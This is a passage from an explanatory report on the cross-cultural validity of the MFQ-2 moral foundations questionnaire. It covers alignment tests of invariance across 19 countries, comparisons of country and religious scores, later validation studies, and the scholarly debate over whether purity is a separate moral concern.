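Answers to the items for each foundation also agree more closely, and their reliability, measured by a coefficient called omega, is above the usual minimum of 0.70. Averaged over the 19 countries, it was 0.90 for care, 0.89 for equality and loyalty, 0.86 for authority, 0.83 for proportionality and 0.82 for purity. The lowest figure for any country was 0.73, for purity in Japan. *The immorality of too much money* reports Cronbach's alpha, an older and usually lower measure, for 20 countries. By that measure, purity reaches only 0.68 in Argentina and Belgium.

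### Comparing 19 countries by alignment

High reliability does not make scores comparable between countries. If everyone in a country reads "chastity" in the same unusual way, their answers will still be consistent with one another. Exactly equal intercepts are almost impossible to achieve across 19 countries, so Atari and colleagues used alignment, a method that statisticians Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén published in 2014.

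The software first fits the model in every country, letting the loadings and intercepts differ between countries. It then looks for the set of country averages that makes most of the loadings and intercepts nearly equal and leaves only a few very unequal. A solution with a few large differences is rated better than one with many moderate differences.

For example, suppose that people in country B answer five of the six loyalty items 0.3 points higher than people in country A, and the sixth 1.1 points higher. For simplicity, suppose also that all the loadings are 1. The average difference is 0.43 points. If that were the true difference in loyalty, five items would be 0.13 too low and one 0.67 too high. Alignment instead estimates the difference as 0.3, so five items match exactly and the sixth is "non-invariant", meaning that it works differently in B.

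Alignment relies on most of the items working properly. If people in B answered all six items half a point higher out of habit, alignment would show a half-point difference in loyalty and no non-invariance. The stricter tests of scalar invariance can't detect this either, because an equal shift in every item looks exactly like a difference in concern for loyalty.

Six items in 19 countries have 114 intercepts per foundation. Muthén and Asparouhov suggest that averages are still trustworthy if no more than 25% are non-invariant. The counts below follow from the percentages that Atari and colleagues published:

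| Foundation | Non-invariant intercepts out of 114 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 6 | 5.3% |
| Proportionality | 13 | 11.4% |
| Authority | 19 | 16.7% |
| Equality | 25 | 21.9% |
| Loyalty | 28 | 24.6% |
| Purity | 45 | 39.5% |

Five foundations fall below the 25% limit, but loyalty, at 24.6%, would have exceeded it with one more non-invariant intercept. The limit is a rule of thumb, so the difference between 24.6% and 26% would mean very little.

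The loadings were almost all equal across countries: only 2.6% of them differed for purity, and none did for the other five foundations. This is a large improvement on the MFQ-1, for which even equal loadings were in doubt. Researchers can therefore compare relationships between variables across these countries, even for purity, whose averages are harder to compare.

Purity clearly fails the test for averages. Its worst item, about treating the human body like a temple, has ten non-invariant loadings or intercepts across the 19 countries. The image has a Christian background, and people who don't know it may take the sentence literally or think of diet and exercise. Atari and colleagues attribute most of purity's non-invariance to Argentina, where all six items had non-invariant intercepts, and Chile, where four did. But these two countries account for only 10 of the 45 non-invariant intercepts.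 Without them, about 34% of purity's intercepts would still be non-invariant, assuming nothing else changed.

Alignment also measures the size of the distortions, and this result is more favorable to purity. Differences in the underlying concern can explain 98.9% of the variation in purity intercepts between countries, compared with 99.5% to 99.9% for the other foundations. So although many purity items are distorted, the distortions are small compared with the differences in concern between countries.

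### Does the new questionnaire predict more?

In September 2021, 1,410 people completed both questionnaires, together with scales the researchers expected to relate to particular foundations. Of their 18 predictions, 17 held. For example, care scores correlated at 0.63 with a measure of empathy, equality scores at 0.56 with support for redistributing income, and purity scores at 0.72 with religiosity, even though the MFQ-2 no longer includes the MFQ-1's question about what God would approve of.

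The researchers then used each questionnaire to predict people's scores on 30 outside measures. The MFQ-2 explained 37% of the variance on average, compared with 30% for the MFQ-1. The advantage remained when they left out proportionality, so it doesn't depend on having an extra foundation. But 82% of the participants were American and the rest came from India and Canada, so the result is weak evidence of how the two questionnaires would compare in Egypt or Peru.

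Some of the other correlations are odd. People with high purity scores also scored higher on a psychopathy scale (0.43), which includes statements like "I enjoy manipulating other people's feelings." People with high equality scores were more in favor of distributing rewards by merit (0.42), although equality and proportionality were unrelated in this sample (0.02). Careless answers could explain part of this. Someone who clicks at random will score unusually high on psychopathy, where most people score low, and unusually low on care, where most people score high. Care and psychopathy were negatively correlated (−0.30). The researchers removed people who failed attention checks, but some careless people can still pass them.

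### Later tests

*Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of personality and value questionnaires, judged the MFQ-2 better than the MFQ-1. It based this judgment on Atari and colleagues' own study, so tests by other researchers matter a good deal.

Zakharin and Bates gave the MFQ-2 to British and American participants in 2023. Wild, Fobi and Möhring (2025) report in *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* that the results supported the six foundations but split loyalty into loyalty to a group and loyalty to a nation. Zakharin and Bates had already found the same split in the MFQ-1, in *Remapping the foundations of morality*. This split also matches the loadings from the 19 countries. Two countries with the same average loyalty score might therefore differ in what people are loyal to, such as their nation in one and their communities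 in the other.

Wild and colleagues analysed the answers of 1,049 trainee teachers at a university in Winneba, Ghana, who filled in the questionnaire on paper and in English in 2022. The six-factor model fitted well, with a comparative fit index of 0.980, but a model with a single general morality factor reached 0.956. This index therefore hardly distinguishes six foundations from one in this sample, although other measures of fit favoured six more clearly. Reliability was lower than in the 19 countries. Cronbach's alpha was 0.58 for purity, 0.66 for proportionality and 0.67 for equality, all below the usual minimum.

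The Ghanaian results give little support to the grouping into individualizing and binding foundations. In the MFQ-2 version of this grouping, care and equality are individualizing, and proportionality is binding, along with loyalty, authority and purity. The estimated correlation between the two groups was 0.97, which makes them practically the same. Atari and colleagues had found much the same when they drew networks of the six foundations in 19 other countries, 16 of which had a single cluster. Ireland and New Zealand had the two groups familiar from the United States, and in Peru equality was grouped with purity.

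In Iran, the new questionnaire did better than the old one, but not in every respect. *The Revised Moral Foundations in Iran* (Hazrati, Nejat and Daneshi, 2025) used two samples. With the first, of 392 people, the researchers let the data determine the factors. Loyalty, authority and purity merged into one factor, while care, equality and proportionality remained separate. With the second, of 989 people, they specified the six foundations in advance, and the data supported that model too. The two results are compatible because closely related foundations can merge when the data determine the factors, even if a model that separates them also fits. The study therefore supports dividing fairness into equality and proportionality more firmly than it supports separating loyalty, authority and purity.

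Researchers in Turkey also found six factors, and *The Spanish moral foundations questionnaire-2* (Magallares, Frisari and Catena-Fernández, 2026) reported adequate reliability in all four of its studies. An Italian team found that intercepts differed between men and women, but in Ghana they were equal. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) is a plan for a test with about 1,200 participants, published before any data were collected. Announcing the analysis in advance prevents researchers from adjusting it to get a better result. The German team expects that purity and loyalty may work less well in a secular country, and will test a version with loyalty split in two. The plan mentions a seven-point answer scale, but the original has five points. If the team uses seven, the German averages will not be directly comparable with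 those of the 19 countries.

### Which countries' scores can be compared

Care and proportionality are the safest foundations to compare between countries, followed by authority. Equality also passes the test, as long as the reader remembers that its items measure support for economic equality. Loyalty scores can be used to identify large differences between countries, but not to rank countries with similar scores.

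The published country scores need more caution than the alignment results suggest. Alignment estimates the averages in a way that gives less weight to items that are out of line with the others, but the table of national scores in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* reports plain averages, in which those items count fully. If people in one country answer one of a foundation's six items half a point too high, their average for that foundation rises by 0.08. If they do so on three items, it rises by 0.25. With about 205 people per country, chance alone can also easily make two countries' averages differ by 0.15 points.

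For purity, this rules out fine comparisons between countries but not coarse ones. A difference of 0.2 points between two countries next to each other in the ranking means nothing. But the averages range from 2.51 in Ireland to 4.19 in Egypt, and for error alone to produce that 1.68-point gap, all six items would have to be badly wrong in the same direction. A habit of giving high answers could skew them that way to some extent, and could do the same in every other foundation.

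The alignment results also apply only to those 19 countries, which do not include India, China or the United States. The studies in Ghana and Iran support using the questionnaire there, but a study within one country cannot show that a score of 4 means the same thing in Accra as in Tokyo.

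## How much loyalty, authority and purity count in different countries

Purity varies more from country to country than any other foundation, and people in countries culturally far from the United States tend to score higher on it. Loyalty follows the same pattern more weakly. Authority doesn't fit the pattern well, since people in some Latin American countries give it higher priority than people in Egypt do. The main evidence is a survey by Atari and colleagues, who gave the MFQ-2 to about 205 people in each of 19 countries.

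### Average scores

These are the averages for eight of the countries, on the scale from 1 to 5. The last column is the average of the six foundations.

| Country | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.38 | 3.56 | 4.37 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 4.19 | 4.18 |
| Saudi Arabia | 4.24 | 3.32 | 4.18 | 4.20 | 4.07 | 3.98 | 4.00 |
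| Nigeria | 4.32 | 2.90 | 4.14 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 3.80 | 3.91 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 3.24 | 4.27 | 3.87 | 3.68 | 3.25 | 3.71 |
| Mexico | 3.77 | 2.87 | 3.80 | 3.78 | 3.94 | 2.81 | 3.50 |
| Japan | 3.03 | 2.27 | 3.14 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 2.73 |
| New Zealand | 3.84 | 2.61 | 3.61 | 3.22 | 3.48 | 2.58 | 3.22 |
| Ireland | 4.01 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 3.29 | 3.49 | 2.51 | 3.33 |

Egyptians score higher than the Irish on every foundation, including care and equality. Of the 19 countries, Nigeria has the highest authority score and Egypt has the highest score on the other five foundations. Japan has the lowest score on every foundation except purity, where Ireland is lowest. Small differences in purity scores mean little because several of the purity items work differently in different countries.

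Some of the samples are also unusual. About 77% of the Nigerians were Christian, although roughly half of Nigeria's population is Muslim. The Swiss and the Belgians answered in French, so their scores are weak evidence about German-speaking Swiss or Dutch-speaking Belgians. The table describing the samples lists Spanish as the language of the Moroccan survey, but few Moroccans speak Spanish, so either the table has a mistake or the sample was far from typical. Participants in every country had to be online and educated enough to fill in a questionnaire, which excluded more people in Kenya than in France.

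### Distance from the United States

Atari and colleagues compared the scores with each country's cultural distance from the United States. The distance is 0.053 for New Zealand, 0.115 for Japan, 0.130 for Nigeria and 0.234 for Egypt. Mexico (0.077) is slightly closer to the United States than France (0.079) is, so the measure doesn't always match the usual idea of the West. The comparison covers 14 of the 19 countries because the other five, including Ireland and Saudi Arabia, have no distance score.

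The first column of figures below gives the published correlations between individuals' scores and their country's distance. The other two columns are calculated from the published averages and distances, counting each country once.

| Foundation | Individuals | Country averages | Country averages without Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Loyalty | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Proportionality | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
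| Care | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Equality | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Authority | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.12 |

The published correlations look modest because people within a country differ so much. When these individual differences are averaged out, purity correlates strongly with cultural distance.

All six correlations are positive, so people in countries less like the United States report more concern for suffering (care) as well as for chastity. All the published correlations except equality's were statistically significant after Atari and colleagues allowed for testing six foundations at once.

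Only purity's link to cultural distance is robust. Egypt is by far the most distant of the 14 countries and also has very high scores, so it accounts for much of every correlation. Without Egypt, the link almost disappears for care, equality and authority, and is much weaker for loyalty. Authority's low position in the table depends heavily on Japan. Leaving out Japan but keeping Egypt raises authority's correlation from 0.34 to 0.72. Fourteen countries are too few to show with confidence that authority is less related to cultural distance than care is.

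Part of the correlation between purity and cultural distance may also come from how researchers measure that distance. They use value surveys, which ask about religion and sexual conduct among many other things. A country whose people disapprove of sex before marriage will therefore tend to be culturally distant from the United States and score high on purity.

### Response style and relative scores

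Egyptians average 4.18 across all six foundations, and Japanese people average 2.73. Egyptians may have stronger moral convictions of every kind, or the two populations may use the scale differently, with Egyptians readily saying that a statement describes them extremely well and Japanese people preferring more moderate answers. All the MFQ-2 items are worded in the same direction, so the scores fit either explanation.

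Suppose two people have the same convictions, but one habitually answers half a point higher. If the first scores 4 on care and 3 on purity, the second scores 4.5 and 3.5. The second person seems to value both more, but the difference between care and purity is one point for both people.

A foundation's relative score is its score minus the average of all six foundations in the same country. In Ireland, the average is 3.33 and purity scores 2.51, so purity's relative score is −0.82. Purity is also well below average in Mexico (−0.69), but close to average in Japan (−0.10) and Egypt (+0.01).

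The raw score measures how strongly people say they hold a concern. The relative score is closer to a measure of priority, which matters when two concerns conflict. Japan and Ireland have nearly the same raw score for purity (2.63 and 2.51), but purity is near the middle of Japanese people's concerns and far below Irish people's other concerns.

Purity still correlates with cultural distance when the scores are relative, at 0.80 across the same 14 countries, so response style can't be the main reason for the link. Loyalty's correlation falls to 0.29, and authority's becomes negative, at −0.42. Care's becomes −0.59, so people in more distant countries express more concern for suffering but give it less priority relative to their other concerns. These changes are partly arithmetic, because a country's six relative scores always add up to zero, so if purity's rises, the other five must fall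 on average.

Relative scores have other limits. If Egyptians really do care more about everything, subtracting the average removes that difference. It also corrects only for habits that shift every answer equally. A person who answers 5 to the care items cannot go higher, so a habit of giving high answers pushes the foundation scores closer together. A habit of answering near the middle does the same. The gap between the highest and lowest foundations is 0.86 points in Egypt and 0.87 in Japan, but 1.50 in Ireland. Even if the Japanese scores were stretched to spread as widely as the Irish ones, purity would be only 0.18 points below Japan's average.

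### Which foundations come first

Purity scores below care in every country. The gap is smallest in Egypt, at 0.19 points, compared with 0.26 in Saudi Arabia, 0.96 in Mexico and 1.50 in Ireland. Authority scores above care in only three Latin American countries: Peru (by 0.19), Mexico (by 0.17) and Colombia (by 0.01, which is no real difference). Loyalty scores 0.11 points above care in Peru and is practically level with it in Egypt, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates.

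These rankings depend partly on which items the researchers chose. Almost anyone can agree that caring for people who have suffered is an important virtue, but admiring people who keep their virginity until marriage is a much stronger commitment. Milder purity items would have raised the purity score everywhere. The equality items are also hard to agree with, since agreeing means believing that everyone should have about the same income. In all 19 countries, the lowest score is for either equality or purity.

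We therefore can't conclude that Egyptians put care before purity when the two conflict. Comparing countries is safer because everyone answered the same items. The gap between care and purity is about eight times as large in Ireland as in Egypt.

### Regional patterns

People often contrast a Western morality with a non-Western one. The relative scores show several non-Western patterns. These are averages over the countries in each group:

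| Group | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, Morocco, Saudi Arabia, UAE | +0.22 | −0.61 | +0.18 | +0.21 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa | +0.44 | −0.87 | +0.18 | +0.17 | +0.29 | −0.21 |
| Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru | +0.34 | −0.63 | +0.35 | +0.22 | +0.36 | −0.64 |
| Japan | +0.30 | −0.46 | +0.41 | −0.07 | −0.06 | −0.10 |
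| Russia | +0.25 | −0.47 | +0.56 | +0.16 | −0.03 | −0.46 |
| Belgium, France, Ireland, Switzerland, New Zealand | +0.49 | −0.42 | +0.38 | +0.05 | +0.15 | −0.64 |

In the four Arab samples, care, loyalty and proportionality scored about the same, and authority and purity scored only slightly lower. A person in these countries who is weighing loyalty to a brother against harm to a stranger starts with roughly equal concern for loyalty and for avoiding harm.

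In the three sub-Saharan countries, care stands out almost as much as in Western Europe. Authority comes second, and purity is lower than in the Arab samples. South Africa's purity score (−0.35) is closer to Peru's than to Nigeria's. Equality, which here means equal incomes, is lower than anywhere else, especially in Nigeria, where it is one point below the country's average.

The Latin American samples are the clearest evidence against a single non-Western pattern. On average, they give purity exactly the same low priority as the Western European countries and New Zealand, but they give more priority than the West to authority and loyalty, and less to care. Chile and Argentina have lower raw purity scores than France, Belgium and Switzerland, although the purity items worked worst in those two Latin American countries. An AI developer who assumed that respect for parents and concern for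 chastity always go together would be wrong about Mexico.

Japan scores lowest on loyalty of any group in the table and slightly below average on authority, which contradicts the common picture of Japan as a society of group loyalty and deference. Japanese people may follow these norms in practice without describing themselves as holding them strongly. The items may also fit Japan badly, because half of the loyalty items are about one's country. In Russia, proportionality scores far above everything else, and care comes second.

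### Religion

Purity differs even more between religious groups than between countries. Atari and colleagues compared 909 Muslims, 1,803 Christians and 815 people with no religion:

| Group | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 4.18 | 3.37 | 4.15 | 4.16 | 4.03 | 3.94 |
| Christians | 4.03 | 2.95 | 3.92 | 3.85 | 3.95 | 3.21 |
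| No religion | 3.72 | 2.81 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 3.26 | 2.45 |

Muslims score highest and people with no religion lowest on all six, so response style may again play a part. The relative scores for purity are in the same order: −0.03 for Muslims, −0.44 for Christians and about −0.75 for people with no religion. Muslims and Christians are much closer on authority, with a raw difference of only 0.08 points. Relative to their other scores, Christians give authority more priority than Muslims do.

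Religion is hard to separate from country in this table. More than four-fifths of the Muslim respondents lived in Egypt, Morocco, Saudi Arabia or the Emirates, so "Muslim" here mostly means "Arab Muslim", and the scores are weak evidence about Muslims in Indonesia or Bangladesh. About one in eight of the non-religious respondents were Japanese, and they probably lower all of that group's scores.

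Which of the three groups a person belongs to accounts for 46% of the variation in purity scores. The country they live in accounts for about 30%, based on the published averages and standard deviations. The figures for group and country are 24% and 18% for loyalty, and 22% and 17% for authority. For care, country accounts for more of the variation (14%) than group does (8%).

Atari and colleagues also conclude that religious differences exceed national ones, but their argument for this is weaker. In one of their statistical models, the variation between religions was six times the variation between countries, but that model apparently predicted how religious people said they were. People with no religion naturally rate themselves as less religious, so the result is weak evidence about moral values.

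The same model is more useful for comparing people of the same religion in the same country. Among people with equal scores on the other five foundations, those one point higher on purity rated themselves 0.75 points more religious, on a scale from 0 to 10. The figures were 0.20 for authority, 0.16 for loyalty and −0.13 for care. Atari and colleagues write that more religious people tend to score lower on care, which holds only when the other five scores are equal. In the simple averages, both religious groups score higher on care than people with no religion.

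### Differences within countries

Differences between people in the same country account for about 70% of the variation in purity and more than 80% of the variation in loyalty, authority and care. The standard deviation for purity, which measures how widely people's scores spread around their country's average, is 0.98 in New Zealand and 0.93 in Ireland. It is smallest in Egypt (0.63), perhaps partly because so many Egyptian answers are close to the top of the scale.

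Suppose a researcher picks one person at random from the Irish sample and one from the Egyptian sample. If the scores follow a bell curve, the Irish person will score higher on purity in about 7% of such pairs, on authority in about 27%, and on care in about 35%. So when two countries are at opposite extremes, nationality is a fairly good guide to who cares more about purity, but a poor guide for the other foundations. For two countries in the middle, such as Mexico and Russia, it is a poor guide even for purity, since the Mexican would score higher in about 35% of pairs.

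Politics explains some of these differences. Atari and colleagues used the six foundations together to predict where participants placed themselves on a ten-point scale from left to right. Authority was the strongest predictor of right-wing views. People who scored one point higher on it placed themselves 0.55 points further to the right, compared with 0.30 for proportionality, 0.24 for loyalty and 0.13 for purity. Higher scores on equality (−0.57) and care (−0.25) predicted more left-wing views.

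In American research, purity is one of the foundations that separate conservatives from liberals, so its small figure here may be surprising. Each figure measures what a foundation adds once the others are known, and people high on purity are usually high on authority too. Even with this overlap, purity is mainly a sign of religion in these countries and authority mainly a sign of politics. People at both political extremes scored somewhat higher on equality and somewhat lower on proportionality than a straight line from left to right would predict.

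Differences between men and women are small by comparison. Women scored 0.16 points higher on equality and 0.09 higher on purity. Men scored 0.09 higher on proportionality and 0.06 higher on loyalty and authority. There was no clear difference on care.

### How the foundations are connected

Two countries can have the same average for each foundation but differ in how the foundations relate to each other. The people who care most about suffering may be the most respectful of authority in one country and the least respectful in the other. Atari and colleagues studied these relationships by drawing a network for each country.

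Each foundation is a point in the network. A line joins two points if people who score high on one foundation also tend to score high on the other, after controlling for the remaining four. So if loyalty and purity were related only because both are related to authority, no line would join them. Stronger relationships get heavier lines, and the method removes very weak ones. An algorithm then looks for groups of points that are more closely connected to one another than to the rest.

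The division into individualizing and binding foundations is not universal. The American network has two groups, but among the 19 countries only Ireland, New Zealand and Peru have two, and Peru's groups are different. The article's count of four two-group samples is almost certainly a slip, because it names only these three, and the other 16 countries each have a single group. In the UK World Values Survey's *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, Atari and Haidt illustrate the contrast with the split American network and the single Moroccan one.

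The shared language can't explain the division, because people in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa also answered in English and their networks had one group. It is harder to rule out the effects of answering habits and sample size. If some people tend to give high answers and others low ones, all six scores rise and fall together, which can merge two groups into one. The American network was based on 515 people and each of the others on about 205, and faint divisions are harder to detect in smaller samples. But sample size is probably not the whole explanation, because Wild and colleagues could hardly tell the two kinds of foundation apart among 1,049 Ghanaians.

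The networks also show how closely each foundation is tied to the others, measured by the total weight of its lines. Authority had the highest total in 14 of the 19 countries. Loyalty had the highest in Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Argentina, equality in Belgium, and proportionality in Morocco.

A country's most connected foundation isn't necessarily its most important one. In Russia, one of the 14 countries, authority is the most connected foundation but ranks only fourth by average score. This means that a Russian's authority score would be the best single predictor of their other five scores.

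Some of authority's connections to other foundations may come from the questionnaire itself. In the pooled data from all 19 countries, several items written for other foundations were more closely associated with the authority items than with those for their own foundation. They include the weak items about a sports team's loyalty (a loading of 0.36 on authority), the body as a temple (0.37) and recognition for merit (0.40). Because these items count toward the loyalty, purity and proportionality scores, they link those scores to the authority score.

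Care and loyalty are both more closely connected to the other foundations in countries further from the United States (across 14 countries, the correlation with distance is 0.76 for care and 0.62 for loyalty). In Nigeria, for example, people who take suffering seriously tend to take loyalty and respect seriously too, whereas an American with a very high care score might have almost any view of tradition.

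### Attitudes to wealth in 20 countries

No second survey of the same countries confirms the averages in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*. *The immorality of too much money* reports MFQ-2 data from 20 countries, but 19 of its samples are exactly the same sizes as those in the earlier paper, and the other is a sample of 449 Americans. The respondents in the 19 countries are apparently the same people, so the study is not a replication. It does show how the scores relate to people's answers to the question "Is it morally wrong to have too much money?"

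In every country, the average rating of great wealth was between "not wrong at all" and "moderately wrong". Within countries, equality was by far the best predictor of condemning it. People one standard deviation higher on equality condemned it by about a third of a standard deviation more, other things being equal (a standardized coefficient of 0.33). Purity also predicted condemnation, but weakly (0.07). People who scored higher on authority (−0.11), loyalty (−0.09) or proportionality (−0.08) were more tolerant, and care made no difference. Purity therefore predicted the opposite attitude from loyalty and authority, even though the theory groups all three together as binding.

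Among the 19 countries, Russians, Swiss and Irish people objected most to having too much money. Within a country, people with higher purity scores tend to condemn it more, but purity cannot explain Ireland's position, because Ireland has the lowest purity score of all. People in richer countries and in countries with less income inequality also objected more. Local conditions like these are therefore likely to matter, along with foundation scores, in predicting a country's answer to a specific question.

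### India, China and Indonesia

The 19 countries do not include India, China or Indonesia, which together have well over a third of the world's people, so any average weighted by population would depend heavily on them. Atari and colleagues did survey Indians and Chinese, but with longer drafts of the questionnaire, so those results are not directly comparable with the averages for the 19 countries. The first group of Indians rated their religiosity 6.73 out of 10, compared with 3.99 for the Americans. Because purity is closely related to religion, it is reasonable to guess that Indians would score high on it, but these Indians were volunteers from a paid online survey pool.

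The best additional evidence comes from research on offensive language. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset in which 4,309 people from 21 countries rated how offensive they found social media comments and then completed the MFQ-2. The participants included 444 people from India and 176 from China, but none from Indonesia. Everyone had to be fluent in English, which makes the Indian and Chinese participants unusual in their own countries.

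Davani and colleagues sorted the participants into six clusters by their moral scores, without using their nationality. The cluster with the highest scores on all six foundations consisted mostly of people from the "Indian cultural sphere" (India and Singapore), sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab countries. The smallest cluster scored low on most foundations and consisted mostly of people from Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand and the "Sinosphere" (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam). Indians made up four-fifths of the participants from their region, so they probably resemble Egyptians and Nigerians in scoring high on all six foundations. The Chinese are harder to place because they made up only a third of the participants from the Sinosphere.

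All the participants answered in English, so translation can't explain why some regions score high on everything and others low. Response style still could, and clusters based on raw scores can't show whether it does. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), an earlier analysis of the same data, found that care differed less between regions than the other foundations did, which agrees with the survey of 19 countries.

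That analysis also tested whether people's moral scores predict how offensive they find comments. People who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive on a five-point scale. For purity, the difference was 0.05 points. The country averages had no statistically significant effect. Countries accounted for only 2.9% of the variation in the ratings and regions for 0.7%, compared with 39.5% for differences between individuals.

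## Whether purity is a moral concern of its own

Purity differs more between countries than any other foundation, and psychologists disagree about it the most. According to moral foundations theory, people who condemn a harmless sexual act are responding to a concern that is separate from care. Critics think these people are responding to harm that outsiders overlook, to a threat to self-control, or to the rules of their religion. An AI that gave weight to purity would be giving weight to something different under each account. The evidence suggests that purity scores measure something care scores miss, but it does not suggest that one psychological mechanism produces all the judgments psychologists classify as purity.

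### The case for a separate concern

People sometimes condemn acts that they call harmless, as some did in the 1993 study about the family that ate its dog. Haidt and two colleagues later pressed people on a story about a brother and sister who have safe, consensual sex. The interviewer rebutted every objection about harm. When people mentioned the risk of deformed children, for example, the interviewer pointed out that the couple had used contraceptives. People ran out of reasons but still thought the act was wrong, which Haidt called "moral dumbfounding".

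That study was never published, but it appears alongside many published ones in the *Purity Evidence List*, an annotated bibliography of research that favours the distinction. Rottman, Kelemen and Young (2014) found that concerns about purity predicted condemnation of suicide far better than concerns about harm did, although suicide plainly harms someone. Young and Saxe (2011) found that intention matters less when people judge violations of purity than when they judge harm. People forgive someone who accidentally poisons a friend more readily than someone who accidentally sleeps with a sibling.

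Judgments of purity also seem to depend much less than judgments of harm on how much wrong a person does and how often (Rottman and Young, 2019). Most people think starving many goats is worse than starving one, but that having sex with one goat is enough to make a person immoral. A later test with 783 people in cities in Burkina Faso, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Tanzania found the same difference, although the amount of wrongdoing had a smaller effect there than in the United States.

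Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues, in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (2022), think that such results may reflect how strange the acts are. Hardly anyone has sex with a goat, so doing so even once reveals a lot about a person's character. Rottman and Young chose not to match their harmful and impure acts for strangeness, because they regard strangeness as part of purity, so their experiment can't separate the effects of strangeness and impurity. But strangeness is probably not the whole explanation. In an earlier paper quoted in the *Purity Evidence List*, Gray and Keeney concluded that severity and weirdness "likely do not account for all differences" between harmful and impure acts.

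The evidence about disgust is weaker than it once looked. People who are easily disgusted score higher on purity, even among people with the same politics, according to *Disgust Sensitivity Relates to Moral Foundations Independent of Political Ideology*. Some of this link arises because the MFQ-1 includes questions about disgusting acts. Disgust at sources of infection predicted purity only slightly, and it predicted loyalty and authority too. *Moral disciplining* (Fitouchi, André and Baumard, 2022) cites a meta-analysis and large replications that suggest a foul smell or a bitter drink does not make people judge others more harshly, contrary to what early experiments seemed to show.

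Answers to the MFQ-2 formed a separate purity factor in its 19 countries. A factor shows that answers are correlated, but not why. Answers to questions about football would also form a factor, so the purity factor doesn't establish that humans have an innate concern for purity.

### The harm account

*The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2017) sets out the main rival theory, that people judge every moral case by one template, in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable victim. The harm need only seem real to the person judging. Someone who thinks lust ruins the soul sees a victim in a story that a psychologist wrote to be victimless. On this theory, conservatives and liberals, or Egyptians and the Irish, have the same basic morality but see harm in different things.

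In one experiment that Gray and colleagues describe, participants who read about an offensive but supposedly harmless act, such as rubbing faeces on a Bible, then rated a child as suffering more than other participants did, as if reading about a sin had brought victims to mind. In another, participants rated how harmful and how impure they found acts that Haidt and his colleagues had used as examples of harm or impurity. After allowing for random error, the two ratings correlated at 0.89, where 1 would make them interchangeable. The acts chosen as examples of harm were rated more impure than those chosen as examples of impurity.

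The second result is strong evidence that people use "impure" as a general word for bad, but weaker evidence that they condemn impure acts because of harm. Someone who thinks an act is very wrong may rate it high on any negative scale, and the correlation would be high whichever judgment came first. In the 1993 interviews, adults usually named no victim.

Haidt, Graham and Ditto replied on the Society for Personality and Social Psychology's blog to the experiments that Schein and Gray published in 2015. They accused Schein and Gray of switching between the bold claim that all morality reduces to harm and the modest claim that harm is the most important or most common moral concern. Haidt and his co-authors accept the modest claim, at least for Western cultures, but argued that the experiments had tested only that one.

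They also objected to the way Schein and Gray had described moral foundations theory. Under the theory, evolution has prepared people to moralize certain kinds of concern, but the foundations don't have to work in isolation. Someone with a prepared concern for purity can find an act impure and also see a victim. And if conservatives see harm in burning a flag in private and liberals don't, proponents of the harm account still have to explain why.

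Their most convincing criticism is of the methods. Schein and Gray had found few significant differences between liberals and conservatives in seven studies, and took this as evidence that the two share one morality. But each study had only 79 to 111 participants, and the "conservatives" included everyone who placed themselves in the middle. With 100 people split evenly, a study will miss a real difference of 0.4 standard deviations about half the time. Counting moderates as conservatives makes the difference smaller and so even harder to detect.

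Both theories have become hard to refute. If purity can operate alongside perceived harm, finding perceived harm doesn't count against the purity theory. Almost any objection counts as a perception of harm if harm includes damage to souls and institutions. The useful test is whether people change their verdict when they stop believing that the act does harm.

### Nine meanings of one word

Gray and colleagues also argue that purity is too loosely defined to be a foundation. They collected 158 papers from 1990 to 2019 that defined moral purity and found about nine meanings:

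| Meaning of purity | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding what disgusts people | 137 | Not doing something revolting, even if it hurts nobody |
| Avoiding infection | 129 | Not eating rotten meat |
| Chastity and sexual taboos | 124 | Not having sex with a relative |
| Keeping to the natural order | 87 | Not doing something unnatural |
| Respecting God | 81 | Following religious beliefs |
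| Protecting the soul | 79 | Refusing to sign a contract that sells one's soul |
| Self-control | 40 | Controlling one's desires |
| Being moral in general | 37 | Not having an unethical deed in one's past |
| Having pure thoughts | 24 | Meditating to keep impure thoughts away |

The average definition combined three or four of these. About three-quarters of the papers defined purity by contrast with harm, openly or by implication. Gray and colleagues think this causes the confusion, since "wrong but not harmful" covers things as varied as "not a cat" does. In 116 papers, the definition also did not match the measure, as when researchers wrote about the soul and then asked about germs.

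Ordinary people find purity less coherent too. Americans rated the standard examples of purity violations as less similar to one another (2.27 on average) than those of harm (2.76) or loyalty (2.89). They also rated the purity examples as a worse fit for the definition of their own category (0.55) than the loyalty (1.17) or harm (1.91) examples.

This is a good criticism of the idea that purity is one mechanism with one trigger, but a weaker criticism of a particular questionnaire, which can measure one of the nine meanings well. The MFQ-2 purity score, for example, is mostly about sexual conduct. But a researcher who calls this score "purity" may easily forget the other meanings. Many liberals, for instance, treat the natural environment as sacred and think pollution is wrong beyond the harm it does to humans. Gray and colleagues note that liberals appear to care more about purity than conservatives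 when the questions are about the environment instead of sex. New Zealand and Ireland might rise in the country rankings if the MFQ-2 asked about polluted rivers.

### Different values or different facts

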